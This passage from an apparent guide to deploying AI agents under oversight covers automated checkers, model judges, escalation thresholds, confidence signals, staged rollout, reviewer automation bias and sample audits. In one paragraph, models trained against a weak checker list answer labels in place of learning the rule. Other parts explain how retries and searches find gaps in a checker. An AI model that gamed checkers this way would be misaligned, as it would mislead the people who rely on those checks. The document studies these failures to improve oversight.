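A checker can compare an output's factual claims with approved documents. For example, if the refund agent tells a customer that the shop accepts returns of sale items within 14 days, the checker looks for a passage in the returns policy that supports this. Code can confirm an exact quotation, but deciding whether a passage supports a paraphrase usually takes a language model, which may get it wrong.

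Even a perfect comparison shows only that the source contains the claim. The maintenance assistant in the first section would have passed this check, because it faithfully repeated an outdated procedure. Checking claims one by one also doesn't reveal omissions, such as an exception for gift cards two paragraphs later in the policy.

### A second model's judgement

A language model can judge almost any output, including emails and summaries that no rule covers. But its approval is the weakest evidence of any automated check, because it is itself a prediction that may be wrong. In 2025, Cai and colleagues compared such a judge with a rule-based checker on competition mathematics, as Gupta and Joshi report. The rule-based checker accepted none of the wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. The model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. At those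 rates, if a system got 10% of its answers wrong, 4.3% of the answers the model accepted would be wrong.

Model judges usually err towards accepting answers, but one scoring model in the survey accepted only 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones.

Reviewing code is harder when the code has already passed its tests, because the obvious errors are gone. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review 90 AI-written patches to Django, a set of tools for building websites. All 90 had passed the benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong according to the extended tests and a later check of the labels. The models could read the code and run their own tests. Depending on the model and on how much work it was set to do, they accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% to 20% of the right ones.

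For Django, the extended tests reject 16.7% of the patches that pass the original tests. Shen and colleagues calculated that if the same share of incoming patches is wrong, wrong patches would still make up 8.8% of those the best reviewer accepts and 14.3% of those the weakest accepts.

The reviewers may have been better than these figures suggest. An AI model later examined the wrong patches and judged that in 32 of the 55 cases, the written request didn't require what the failing test checked. It found a clear requirement in only six, and the largest model, Opus, accepted one or two of those six, depending on its setting. Also, 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch had described the defect. More complete written requirements might therefore improve such a checker more than a stronger model would.

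Judges make some of the same errors as each other, just as voters do, so adding a second judge helps less than its own detection rate suggests. At one setting, Opus rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku, a much cheaper model, rejected 27. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 34. If their errors had been independent, it would have stopped about 42.

### Retrying until something passes

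A system can use a checker to retry until an output passes. This works well for Agent B from the first section, which has a 90% chance of completing any request. The checker from the refund example accepts an output for 99.8% of Agent B's requests within three attempts, and 1.2% of those accepted outputs are wrong, the same share as after one attempt.

It works badly for Agent A, which always completes the same 900 requests and always fails the other 100. Suppose each wrong output has a separate 10% chance of getting past the checker:

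| Attempts allowed | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 900 | 27 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 900 | 65 | 6.7% |
| Unlimited | 900 | 100 | 10% |

After three attempts, nearly every request that Agent A can complete has passed. Further attempts mostly give wrong outputs more chances to pass, and with unlimited attempts the error rate is the same as with no checker. When the agent can't complete a request, an output passes only if the checker misses its errors, so retrying selects for exactly those errors. If the agent produced the same wrong output each time and the checker always gave it the same verdict, retrying would change nothing.

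Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed this with real models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They let models make up to 200 attempts at short programming problems, used the original tests as the checker, and then judged the accepted programs with a much larger set of tests. Problems that needed more attempts were usually harder, and the programs that eventually passed were more often wrong. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For weak models it could be zero, meaning it was better not to use the model. Weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed, so in many cases no number of retries could match a single attempt by a stronger model. The study used models from 2024, but the argument applies to any checker that sometimes accepts errors.

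Proof checkers almost never accept an invalid proof, so a proof that passes can be trusted even if the AI model made thousands of failed attempts first. Without an exact checker, extra attempts soon stop helping. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), choosing answers to mathematics problems by voting or with scoring models stopped improving before 100 attempts.

A system that searches for gaps in a checker finds more of them. In Rajan's audit, a program tried to find incorrect patches that would pass a benchmark's tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. Training a model against a checker can have a similar effect, because the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever passes. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles in which models had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether their answers gave the right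 labels for the examples. Models trained against this checker learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

Developers can limit the number of attempts, or run a second checker once on the output that finally passes, never using it for retries. After ten attempts by Agent A, a second checker with the same detection and false-rejection rates would lower the residual error rate from 6.7% to about 0.8%, provided it didn't miss the same errors as the first.

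## Deciding which cases to hand to a person

When a checker rejects an output, or when nobody can build a good enough checker, the system can escalate the case, which means passing it to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles without escalation. Escalating every case would defeat the purpose of automation, so the system needs a rule for choosing which cases to escalate and an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong on each one.

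### The threshold for a single case

Selective prediction began with machines that read printed characters. A worn "8" can look like a "3", so a machine that has to name every character will misread some. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading as a statistical decision and let the machine reject a character instead of naming it. This work led to what is now known as Chow's rule, which is to reject a character when the expected loss from a mistake is greater than the loss from rejecting.

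Suppose the refund agent has reached a decision that is right with probability p. A wrong decision costs L on average, and a person's review costs c_r. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, so the agent should act only if

(1 − p)L < c_r, which means p > 1 − c_r/L.

If an error costs $50 and a review costs $2, the agent should act without review only when it is at least 96% sure, since 1 − 2/50 = 0.96. At exactly 96%, acting and asking for a review have the same expected cost. The threshold would be 80% for a $10 error and 99.8% for a $1,000 error.

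This version assumes that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers get 2% of cases wrong, escalating costs $3 instead of $2, and the threshold falls to 94%. With reviewer errors included, the rule is the break-even formula applied to one case, leaving out the agent's own cost because the agent has already done its work.

Both costs can vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives each case its own cost of rejection. If a disputed claim needs a specialist who charges $20, the threshold for that claim drops to 60%. Errors also differ in size. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the general form of the rule, which is to reject a case when its expected loss reaches the cost of rejecting it. An agent with a 3% chance of a $20 mistake and a 1% chance of a $300 mistake is 96% sure, but its expected loss is $3.60,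 so a $2 review is worth paying for.

A company that doesn't know these costs can instead decide how many cases its staff have time to review. Chow also considered minimising errors for a fixed rate of rejection. If staff can review 100 cases a day, the agent sends them the 100 with the lowest confidence scores. The scores only have to rank the cases correctly.

### Errors and coverage

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate among the cases the system still handles. A graph of error rate against coverage shows what error rate to expect at each level of review. An early example comes from character recognition. For a conference on reading census forms, more than 25 organisations submitted their programs' readings of handwritten digits, with a confidence for each. Geist and Wilkinson (1992) fitted a curve to the results in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate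 for Isolated Handprint Characters*.

Three imaginary agents show why average accuracy isn't enough to predict this curve. The table gives the error rate among the cases each agent handles itself:

| Agent | 50% coverage | 80% coverage | 100% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, with most errors at low confidence | 0.4% | 1.9% | 10% |
| 90% accurate, with errors at all levels of confidence | 7.0% | 8.1% | 10% |
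| 95% accurate, with confidence unrelated to errors | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If the company tolerates an error rate of 2%, the first agent can handle 80% of cases, while the other two exceed the limit at all of these shares. The 95% accurate agent makes half as many errors overall, but nobody can tell which cases contain them. Discrimination therefore matters more than average accuracy when the limit is strict. If the company tolerated 6%, the 95% accurate agent would be the best choice because it could handle every case without review.

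Calibration matters less because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, Chow's rule requires only knowing on which side of the threshold a case falls. With a threshold of 96%, it makes no difference whether the agent's chance of being right is 97% or 99%. An agent that always overstates its confidence by the same amount can still work well if its developers raise the threshold to match.

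If the agent's probabilities are accurate, its error rate can be calculated from its rejection rates at different thresholds, a large advantage that Chow described in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that lowering the threshold from 96% to 95% lets the agent handle 100 more cases. Each has a 4% to 5% chance of being wrong, so the change adds between four and five errors on average. Adding up such steps from the highest confidence downwards gives the total at any threshold, without anyone checking the answers. The threshold applies to the least certain case the agent accepts, so at a threshold of 96%, the average error rate among all accepted cases will be lower than 4%.

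If the probabilities are wrong, this calculation fails, and a single threshold may no longer be the best policy. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) then recommends a separate threshold for each class of answer. The refund agent might need 97% stated confidence to approve a claim of damage but only 90% to approve the return of an unopened item.

### Signals of confidence

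The simplest signal is the confidence a model gives when prompted for it. This works with any model, but the numbers are often too high and too similar. *READY or Not*, the work on deploying agents in companies, collected stated confidence from 16 agents that answered questions about medical records. Their average confidence was 89% for "yes" answers, which were right 86% of the time, but still 80% for "medically ambiguous" answers, which were right only 34% of the time.

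Stated confidence can also be too coarse. In the same test, the Gemini models gave 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, so no threshold can separate those cases from one another.

Token probabilities are finer. One way to use them, which Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, take from earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues, is to show a model its own answer and ask whether it is correct. The software then reads the probabilities of the next token:

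confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

One way to estimate confidence in an answer is to ask a model whether the answer is correct, then divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.08, the confidence is 0.9. The check needs little computation because the model produces only one token, and a larger model can check a smaller one's answers. But not every provider discloses token probabilities. The probability of the answer's own words is a less reliable guide, because it can be low just because there are many ways to phrase the same facts.

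Software can estimate confidence from the agreement between samples, without access to the model's probabilities. If it sends the model the same question ten times and nine answers match, the confidence is 0.9. Like voting, this multiplies the computation, requires answers that can be compared, and can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

Developers can also train a separate program on past cases with known results to predict the agent's errors. It could use the type of request, the number of failed tool calls or, with an open model, the model's internal activity. It can learn to spot weaknesses that the agent never reports, such as trouble with gift card requests. But it needs many examples of errors and goes out of date when the agent changes.

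A much simpler kind of training converts raw scores into probabilities. Fanconi and van der Schaar do this with 100 labelled answers. The conversion normally keeps the cases in the same order, so the curve of errors against coverage stays the same. It improves calibration but not discrimination.

Plain facts about a case can be as informative as any of these scores. In a control experiment, *READY or Not* sent every answer of "indeterminate" to a person, along with other answers that had low confidence. Averaged over many reliability targets, this required review of 48.9% of cases, compared with 53.0% for confidence alone. It saved reviews because the indeterminate answers were right only about half the time, although the researchers had expected it to waste them.

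### Escalating when the reasoning runs long

Reasoning models tend to write more when a problem is hard for them, so the length of their output can help identify difficult cases without extra computation. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, tested this on 500 questions from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Their system sent a question to a person whenever the model's output exceeded a certain length.

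Escalating 7.5% of the questions cut the error rate of Qwen3 235B, an open model, from about 3% to 1%. The model made about 14 errors, and about nine of them were among the 38 questions escalated. Because only about five errors remained, the true error rate after escalation could be as high as 2.3%. DeepSeek R1's accuracy rose from 94% to 97% when the system escalated 20% of questions, with most of the gain coming from the first 7.5%. OpenAI's o3 didn't improve. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI's training has weakened the link between length and uncertainty. If so, developers would have to test length as a signal on each new model.

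The second system in the study aimed to save time. Every question went first to Llama 3.1 405B, a faster model without extended reasoning. It answered the question, passed it to the reasoning model or sent it directly to a person, depending on its confidence, which was based on token probabilities. When Llama handled 60% of questions without the reasoning model, the average time per question fell by 38% with Qwen3 and 37% with R1, and the cost with R1 fell by 46%. The time savings were smaller than expected because the questions left for the reasoning model were the slow ones.

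The faster system was much less reliable. Averaged over escalation rates from 0% to 20%, the accuracy of the answers it gave with Qwen3 fell from 99% to 93%. When Llama handled half of the questions, the system had to escalate 15% to 20% of them before it made fewer errors than a reasoning model alone. The study assumed the person would answer instantly and make no mistakes, so it did not measure how much the escalated questions would cost or how many of them a real expert would get wrong.

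### Models that decide for themselves

In many agents, the model itself decides whether to go ahead or ask a person, without outside software comparing its confidence with a threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight models make this choice, using records of real human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films. The model first predicted the outcome, for example whether a lender had approved a loan. It then saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate.

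The prompt usually included a rule of thumb with a stated accuracy, such as that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. By varying this accuracy, the researchers could estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time:

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalated half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
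| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |

A value over 100% means the fitted line never fell to half, so the model would mostly escalate even with a perfect rule. Neither size nor model family explained the differences. The prompts behind these figures didn't mention costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini without specifying costs in the prompt would drastically change its escalation policy by accident.

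The researchers also removed the stated accuracy and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. These estimates were too high in 201 of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

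Overconfidence has the same effect as a lower threshold. If the refund agent's estimate of its chance of being right is three points too high, it will act on cases where the true chance is only 93%. The expected loss on such a case is $3.50, which is more than the $2 a review would cost.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which puts the right threshold at 75%. They counted how often each model made the cheaper choice:

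| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs helped Qwen substantially only when it could also reason about them. Fine-tuning worked better still. The training examples showed how to read the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The tuned model made the right choice in at least 98% of cases on every dataset, including the films, which it hadn't seen in training.

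The model got this near-perfect score only when the prompt stated the accuracy. When the prompt left it out, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and made the right choice about 84% of the time. That share fell to between 48% and 68% when an error was counted as four times as bad as escalating. The model had learned to do the arithmetic of Chow's rule, which takes one line of ordinary code, but not to recognise its own mistakes.

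### Correct answers withheld

Any rule that escalates doubtful cases will also escalate many that the system would have got right. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) measured how many by testing 11 models on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. In the main method, the model lists the facts it needs to answer a question, rates its confidence in each, and answers only if the average rating is at least 0.9.

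The models answered 87.6% of the questions and got 8.9% of all questions wrong, down from 13.1% with ordinary step-by-step prompting. Each model withheld about 100 answers on average. With ordinary prompting, the models had answered 68.7% of those withheld questions correctly and 31.3% incorrectly. If they had withheld answers at random, the share answered incorrectly would have been only about 13%.

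Withholding about two correct answers for each error is worthwhile if an error costs more than 3.2 times as much as a review. If an error costs $50 and a review costs $2, the 100 reviews would cost about $200 and prevent about $1,600 of losses.

At those prices, the models withheld too few answers. Of the answers they gave, 10.3% were wrong, so the average expected loss per answer was more than $5, and having a person review every question would have been cheaper. A stricter threshold might have helped, but most scores were high, so raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced coverage by less than one percentage point.

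### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

When you choose among many thresholds, an unsafe one may pass by luck, just as when you choose among many versions of a system. Learn then Test, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2021, controls this risk by treating every threshold as unsafe until the labelled cases provide strong evidence that its error rate is below the limit.

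Suppose the shop has 1,000 labelled requests and wants at most 2% errors among the refunds the agent decides itself. It lists its thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at the results, then tests them in that order:

| Confidence required | Requests handled | Errors | 95% upper bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 97% | 450 | 3 | 1.7% |
| 95% | 600 | 7 | 2.2% |

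The first two thresholds pass. The third has an observed error rate of 1.2%, but it fails because seven errors in 600 cases don't rule out a true rate above 2%. The shop stops there and uses the 97% threshold, which gives it 45% coverage.

Because the shop tests the thresholds in a fixed order, it doesn't have to divide the permitted 5% chance of a mistake among them. It can approve an unsafe threshold only if the strictest unsafe one passes its test by luck, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Cho and Sun give the same kind of assurance for the settings they approve for answers about financial reports.

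Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes a weaker promise with a simpler calculation. Given n labelled cases and a limit α, it picks the loosest threshold for which

(wrong decisions the agent would have acted on + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 labelled requests and a limit of 1%, the agent may act wrongly on at most nine of them. The added 1 allows for the next request going wrong. The method works because raising the threshold never increases the number of wrong decisions the agent acts on.

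Its limit applies to all requests, including those that go to staff. If half go to staff, a limit of 1% of all requests allows errors on 2% of those the agent decides. The limit also holds only on average over the samples of labelled cases that the shop might have drawn. An unlucky sample can produce a threshold with a higher error rate, whereas Learn then Test limits the chance of that to a stated 5%.

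Neither method guarantees anything about an individual case or a particular group of cases. Suppose the agent gets 10% of requests with a photograph of damage wrong, and 1% of all other requests. If 5% of the requests it handles include such a photograph, its overall error rate is 1.45%. That is within the shop's 2% limit, even though the error rate for requests with photographs is five times the limit.

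The guarantees also require new cases to come from the same source as the labelled ones. If 30% of requests later include photographs, the overall error rate rises to 3.7%, but the formula still gives the same threshold because it uses only the old cases. Updating the model also voids the guarantees, since a score of 97% from the new version may correspond to a different error rate.

Fanconi and van der Schaar let their system adjust its thresholds during use, learning from the answers people give to the questions it escalates. Those answers provide evidence about doubtful cases but not about confident mistakes, which take effect without anyone seeing them. To detect those mistakes, someone also has to check a sample of the cases the system handled itself.

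### Sixteen agents on clinical audits

*READY or Not*, a paper from Scale AI, measures how much human review an agent needs to reach a required level of reliability. The agents audited medical records, answering questions such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They could answer "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and had to state their confidence. The study ran 16 agents on 750 cases each.

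The reliability of the whole system is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h,

where c is coverage, a is the agent's accuracy on the cases it handles itself, and h is the share of escalated cases that people get right. The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each agent, aiming five percentage points above the target. They then tested that threshold once on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower 95% bound on R reached the target. The five-point margin proved important. Over a range of targets, 95% of the chosen thresholds qualified with it and only 46% without it.

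GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had nearly the same accuracy, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person, while Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. Sonnet 5 also had better discrimination. Given a random right answer and a random wrong answer, it assigned higher confidence to the right one 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4, counting ties as half.

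Accuracy and discrimination were nearly unrelated across the 16 agents (correlation −0.12). Accuracy largely determined how many errors remained at a given coverage, and the three most accurate agents had the lowest review rates. Discrimination mattered mainly between agents of similar accuracy.

At the same reliability target, Qwen 3.7 Plus needed a person to review 61.9% of cases and MiniMax M3 only 33.9%, although the two were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence better separated correct answers from wrong ones. Qwen's stated confidence took only a few values, so the nearest threshold that met the target was much stricter than necessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. GLM 5.2 escalated just 10.9% of cases and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it failed because the lower bound of that estimate, 72.5%, was below the target.

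All these figures assume that people get 90% of escalated cases right. Nobody actually reviewed the cases, and the assumption takes no account of how difficult they are, although the cases that confuse an agent may also be harder for a clinician. The gap between the two main agents depends heavily on this number:

| Assumed share of reviews that are right | Review needed with Sonnet 5 | Review needed with GPT-5.4 |
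|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

With perfect reviewers, the difference almost disappears.

The 76% target is also modest, since it is only about three percentage points above what either agent achieved alone and allows nearly one case in four to be wrong. Both systems exceeded it, with estimated reliabilities of 85.6% for Sonnet 5 and 82.8% for GPT-5.4. But these averages include the reviewed cases. Among the answers that would have gone out without review, about 16% of Sonnet 5's and 22% of GPT-5.4's were wrong. If the assumption about reviewers is right, having people check everything would give 90% reliability. At a target of 85%, every agent had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person.

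A stricter definition of success raises the amount of review further. In 21.9% of all runs, the agent made a serious mistake in how it investigated the case, sometimes while still reaching the right answer. Counting those runs as failures raised the share of cases that needed review, averaged over the whole range of targets, from 53.0% to 69.8%. At the 76% target, Sonnet 5 then needed review on 41.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 on 46.9%, while two more Gemini models could no longer handle any cases on their own.

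## Moving from reviewed to unattended operation

A company rarely has enough evidence to let a new system act alone from the first day. Staged deployment gives the system more freedom step by step, and each stage produces the evidence for the next. For the refund agent, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What happens | Evidence for moving on | Reasons to go back a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
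| Recording | Staff handle refunds while software records what they see and do | The records cover a full business cycle and all common requests | None, as this is the start |
| Silent running | The agent decides live requests, but nobody uses its decisions | It agrees with staff, or experts prefer its decisions where the two differ | Requests or screens appear that the records don't cover |
| Suggestions | Staff accept or correct each proposal | Independent checks put the error rate on confident cases below the limit | Staff correct more proposals than before, or find a serious error |
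| Unattended action on confident cases | The agent acts above a confidence threshold, and staff handle the rest | Audits confirm the error rate in live use | Audited errors, complaints or repeat contacts pass a limit set in advance |
| Wider coverage | The agent takes on new kinds of request | The same evidence, collected separately for each kind | The same limits, applied to each kind separately |

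Silent running is safe, but it can't show whether an agent can finish a long task. After each step, the agent sees the result of the employee's action instead of its own, so its early mistakes don't affect later steps as they would in real use. The suggestion stage tests this better because the agent has to continue from its own approved actions.

### T-Tech's customer support system

The company T-Tech took a bank's support chats through most of these stages, as Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*. The bank's operators chat with customers while working through guided procedures on an internal system, for example to check an account or update a customer's details. T-Tech automated this work as follows:

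1. **Recording.** Software logged the operators' work, typically for a week. Each record contained the last 30 chat messages, the relevant contents of the screen and the operator's next action.
2. **The action model.** The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to predict that next action. It tested the model on recorded sessions instead of running it silently on live ones.
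3. **Suggestions.** The model carried out harmless steps itself, such as switching screens. Operators accepted or corrected its "critical" actions, such as sending a message or closing a chat.
4. **The critic.** The team trained a second model on these verdicts to predict whether an operator would accept a critical action. Its score is the probability it assigns to "accept".
5. **Confirmed endings.** The software carried out critical actions that scored above a threshold, but an operator had to approve the end of every session.
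6. **Unattended sessions.** The software could then complete whole sessions. If an action scored too low, an operator took over, and the model could resume later from the updated screen.

The team chose the threshold so that operators would accept a required share, such as 90%, of the critical actions above it. The team set the first value from recorded verdicts, then adjusted it during the stage of confirmed endings based on how many endings operators rejected and the corrections they had to make.

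Each topic, or group of similar requests, has its own action model and critic, and the software tracks corrections and customer satisfaction for each topic. If either measure crosses its limit, the software turns off unattended action for that topic and returns to suggestions. The team then retrains both models on recent records, sets a new threshold and requires confirmed endings again before it restores full automation. Topics with few recorded examples stay in the suggestion stage until operators have provided enough.

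On recorded sessions, the small tuned model chose the same tool as the operator 79% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemini 3 Pro, the best prompted large model. When the details of the action also had to match, the figures were 65% and 33%. The small model had learned the bank's procedures from thousands of examples, whereas the large models had only a general prompt. The team didn't test a large model with the full procedures in its instructions because it considered them too much work to prepare. The comparison therefore shows the value of the operators' records but doesn't show that the small model is more capable.

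In live use, operators accepted 87% of the proposed clicks, 85% of the proposals to close a chat and 92% of the transfers to a colleague, but only 51% of the written messages. The team analysed 9,370 rejected suggestions of all kinds and estimated that 37% were acceptable and 43% were errors by the model. When operators rejected an acceptable suggestion, they had often softened the wording or made an optional check first. Some of the rejected messages were therefore probably good enough to send. The critic learned from the operators' decisions to accept or reject suggestions, so its score partly reflects their taste.

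### What the trials could detect

T-Tech compared the system with three alternatives by randomly assigning customers to groups:

| Alternative | Customers per group | Operator time per customer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators without AI | 15,500 | 227 → 139 seconds | 39% |
| A scripted chatbot backed by operators | 77,000 | 125 → 105 seconds | 16% |
| The same system with confirmed endings | 17,000 | 188 → 150 seconds | 20% |

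For the last comparison, the paper reports a reduction of 25%, but its own averages give 20%.

In the trial against operators without AI, 45% of sessions ran from start to finish without an operator. Some of these customers may have given up, because the figure includes chats in which the customer stopped replying, and anyone who wrote again later started a new session. The time saving is more dependable because it is averaged per customer and so includes any return visits during the trial. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a person must approve messages. Its ethics statement requires this, but its description of the system allows the critic to approve them.

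"Correct" meant a high score on the form the quality department already used for its staff. Trained evaluators gave each chat up to 100 points without knowing how it had been handled. They deducted points for unsolved problems, false information and missed identity checks, but also for filler words, bad grammar and a dull tone. Borovkov and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in any of the three trials, but don't report the scores.

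That result is consistent with a fair number of failures. The evaluators scored 400 chats a day, enough to measure a day's average to within about three points. If they scored that many a day from each group in a seven-day trial, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points. If automation lowered the score of one chat in every 100 from 100 to zero, the average would fall by one point, and the trial would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting it. Since 45% of sessions ran unattended, that would be one in every 45 unattended chats. Better grammar in other chats could also have offset some of the loss.

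### Why reviewers miss errors

The suggestion stage depends on people noticing when the system is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and overlook evidence against it, can make them miss its errors. At T-Tech, an operator who accepted a wrong suggestion would have made the action model look better than it was and trained the critic to approve the same mistake.

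Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it and rated their confidence, they chose four or five out of five. A company therefore can't rely on reviewers to report when they haven't checked enough. The time they spent was a better sign, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't.

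How easily people catch an error depends on what they need to know to spot it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people compared figures labelled as AI suggestions with tables from company reports. They caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits, but only 31% of those they had to apply the reporting rules to spot. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference. People with favourable attitudes towards AI missed more errors than sceptics.

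More than half of the scored suggestions in that experiment were wrong. Errors are much rarer in a system that is nearly ready for unattended use, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images without AI advice. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those images on average. Taking the majority view of seven students raised the miss rate, because most of them tended to make the same mistake.

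If the same effect applies to reviewing AI output, a better system could lead to worse results, as it can with an automatic checker. For example, if an agent's error rate fell from 10% to 5% but reviewers then caught only half of the errors instead of four fifths, the share of wrong outcomes would rise from 2% to 2.5%.

Expertise and training only partly protect reviewers from AI errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Those who received ordinary ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received advice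 with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier experiment that found a larger effect, in which very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

Warning reviewers about specific cases seems to help more than showing them an agent's work more clearly. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people tried a clearer display of an agent's assumptions and steps. They found errors faster, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate, and they felt more confident when they missed an error. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors that combined information about ChatGPT's general accuracy with a traffic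 light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

Seeing a failure also makes people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In the programming experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a company could keep reviewers alert by regularly inserting known errors and telling them which ones they missed. A field experiment by Epping and colleagues supports this. People missed fewer cancerous cells when the practice images that came with feedback contained more of them. Inserted errors also let the company estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch.

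Laboratory experiments may underestimate reviewers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did work that resembled their own jobs. Human review can also remove most errors when they are common. *For the record*, a review of medical dictation software, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people corrected the notes. Omissions may be harder to find because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

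### Auditing a sample

Once the agent acts alone, the company can replace full review with a careful audit of a random sample. If a share e of the outputs is wrong, the chance that n audited cases include at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)^n:

| True error rate | 100 cases | 300 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

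An audit of 100 cases has a 63% chance of finding at least one error if the error rate is 1%, and a 95% chance if it is 3%. Finding no errors is therefore good evidence against a 3% error rate but weak evidence against a 1% rate.

If the auditors notice only half of the errors in the cases they check, their chance of finding at least one at a 1% error rate drops from 63% to 39%. Because they check far fewer cases than full reviewers would, they have time to work out each answer themselves before looking at the agent's, which prevents the agent's answer from influencing them.

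An audit measures the error rate but leaves most individual errors in place. If the refund agent handles 10,000 requests a month with a 1% error rate, an audit of 300 will find about three of the 100 errors. At $5 a check, the audit costs $1,500, while reviewing every request would cost $50,000. The saving is worth the missed errors if each one costs $50, but not if a single error could ruin a customer. The company can keep reviewing every case of the kinds where errors are most expensive and audit the rest.

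The shop also needs to decide in advance which results will end unattended operation. Suppose the agent normally gets 1% of cases wrong, staff audit 100 a week, and the shop returns to suggestions if at least four are wrong. This rule would cause about one false alarm a year. If the error rate jumped to 5%, the rule would have a 74% chance of catching the change in the first week and a 93% chance within two weeks. Until then, the agent would keep making five times as many errors as usual, so the shop also needs faster signals, such as complaints and the share of requests the agent escalates.

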